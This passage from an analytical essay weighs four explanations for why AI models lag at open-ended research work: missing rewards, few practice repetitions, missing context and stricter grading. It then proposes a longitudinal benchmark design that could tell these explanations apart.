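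The two measures can diverge when extra computing no longer helps an expert much. Suppose an expert's score grows with the logarithm of the computing used, $s = a + b \ln C$. A model that scores $\Delta$ higher with the same computing then has an efficiency multiplier of

$$M = e^{\Delta/b}$$

If $b$ is small, a slightly better score looks like a large gain in efficiency. With $b = 2$, a lead of 2 points gives an efficiency multiplier of 2.7, and a lead of 4 points gives 7.4. People could therefore cite the multiplier to argue that research taste is taking off, or the score to cast doubt on it.

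The evidence so far supports a lag in open-ended work. It doesn't show a lower ceiling.

### Four explanations for the lag

The simplest explanation is that models lack rewards for open-ended work. This fits Epoch's October results, in which models did best at coding and data analysis, but it doesn't fit OpenAI's low figure for serving code or the models' failure in InnovationEval at a task with a measurable result.

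Long tasks may be hard because a model can practise them so few times, as Dwarkesh Patel argues. This explanation fits InnovationEval well. But a model can practise drawing charts thousands of times a day, and Fable 5.1 still drew a cluttered one, so repetition isn't enough without a good judge of charts. *TasteVal* also fits the explanation poorly, since its experiments use up to 40 hours of GPU time and Opus 5.5 still beat the experts.

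Some failures may come from missing context. An Epoch employee has read months of messages about what colleagues like, and can ask questions before starting. Mollick wonders whether his vague request caused some of Fable's faults, and the quick repairs suggest that a better request would have avoided those faults. More context doesn't always help. Fable 5.1 had the style examples for its chart and Fable 5 had the whole SDPO paper, but both still fell short.

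The last possibility is that people grade open-ended work more strictly than code. A program usually has to pass its tests, while Epoch expects work it could use without changes. Coding scores also fall when graders apply a maintainer's standard, as in FrontierCode 2.0. Strictness probably explains much of why no model passed any task. It can't explain why two models with similar benchmark scores ended up 17 points apart under the same standard, or why a model submitted an experiment whose main finding was caused by a faulty setting.

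These explanations can all be partly true. Strict grading and missing rewards seem to explain most of Epoch's results, and a lack of practice seems to explain most of InnovationEval's.

### Measurements that would separate them

Researchers could keep a fixed set of tasks, half checkable and half not, with short and long tasks in each half, and give it to every new model. The same experts would grade everything without knowing who did the work, and some of it would come from people. Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

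| Explanation | What the scores would show over time |
|---|---|
| Missing rewards | Among tasks of equal length, the open-ended ones improve more slowly until developers train on them with a good judge |
| Few repetitions | Long tasks improve slowly whether or not a program can check them, and faster once developers can simulate them cheaply |
| Missing context | Scores jump when a model can read internal records and ask questions, even without new training |
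| Strict graders | The gap shrinks when checkable work has to meet the same standard, and human work often fails too |

To isolate the effect of judges, outsiders would also need to know when a company began training against them in a particular field. Suppose a company starts with legal memos, and its scores there rise from 50 to 70 while its scores in a similar field without a judge rise from 50 to 62. The judge's contribution would be about

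$$(70 - 50) - (62 - 50) = 8 \text{ points}$$

provided that the two fields would otherwise have improved equally and that little of the new skill carried over from one to the other.

Such a series is hard to maintain while models change this quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a post from METR, warn that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. A task that every model passes can no longer show improvement, so the set would need tasks far too hard for today's models. It should also keep tasks that models have mastered, such as Epoch's chart task, because without them the record would show only what models still can't do.
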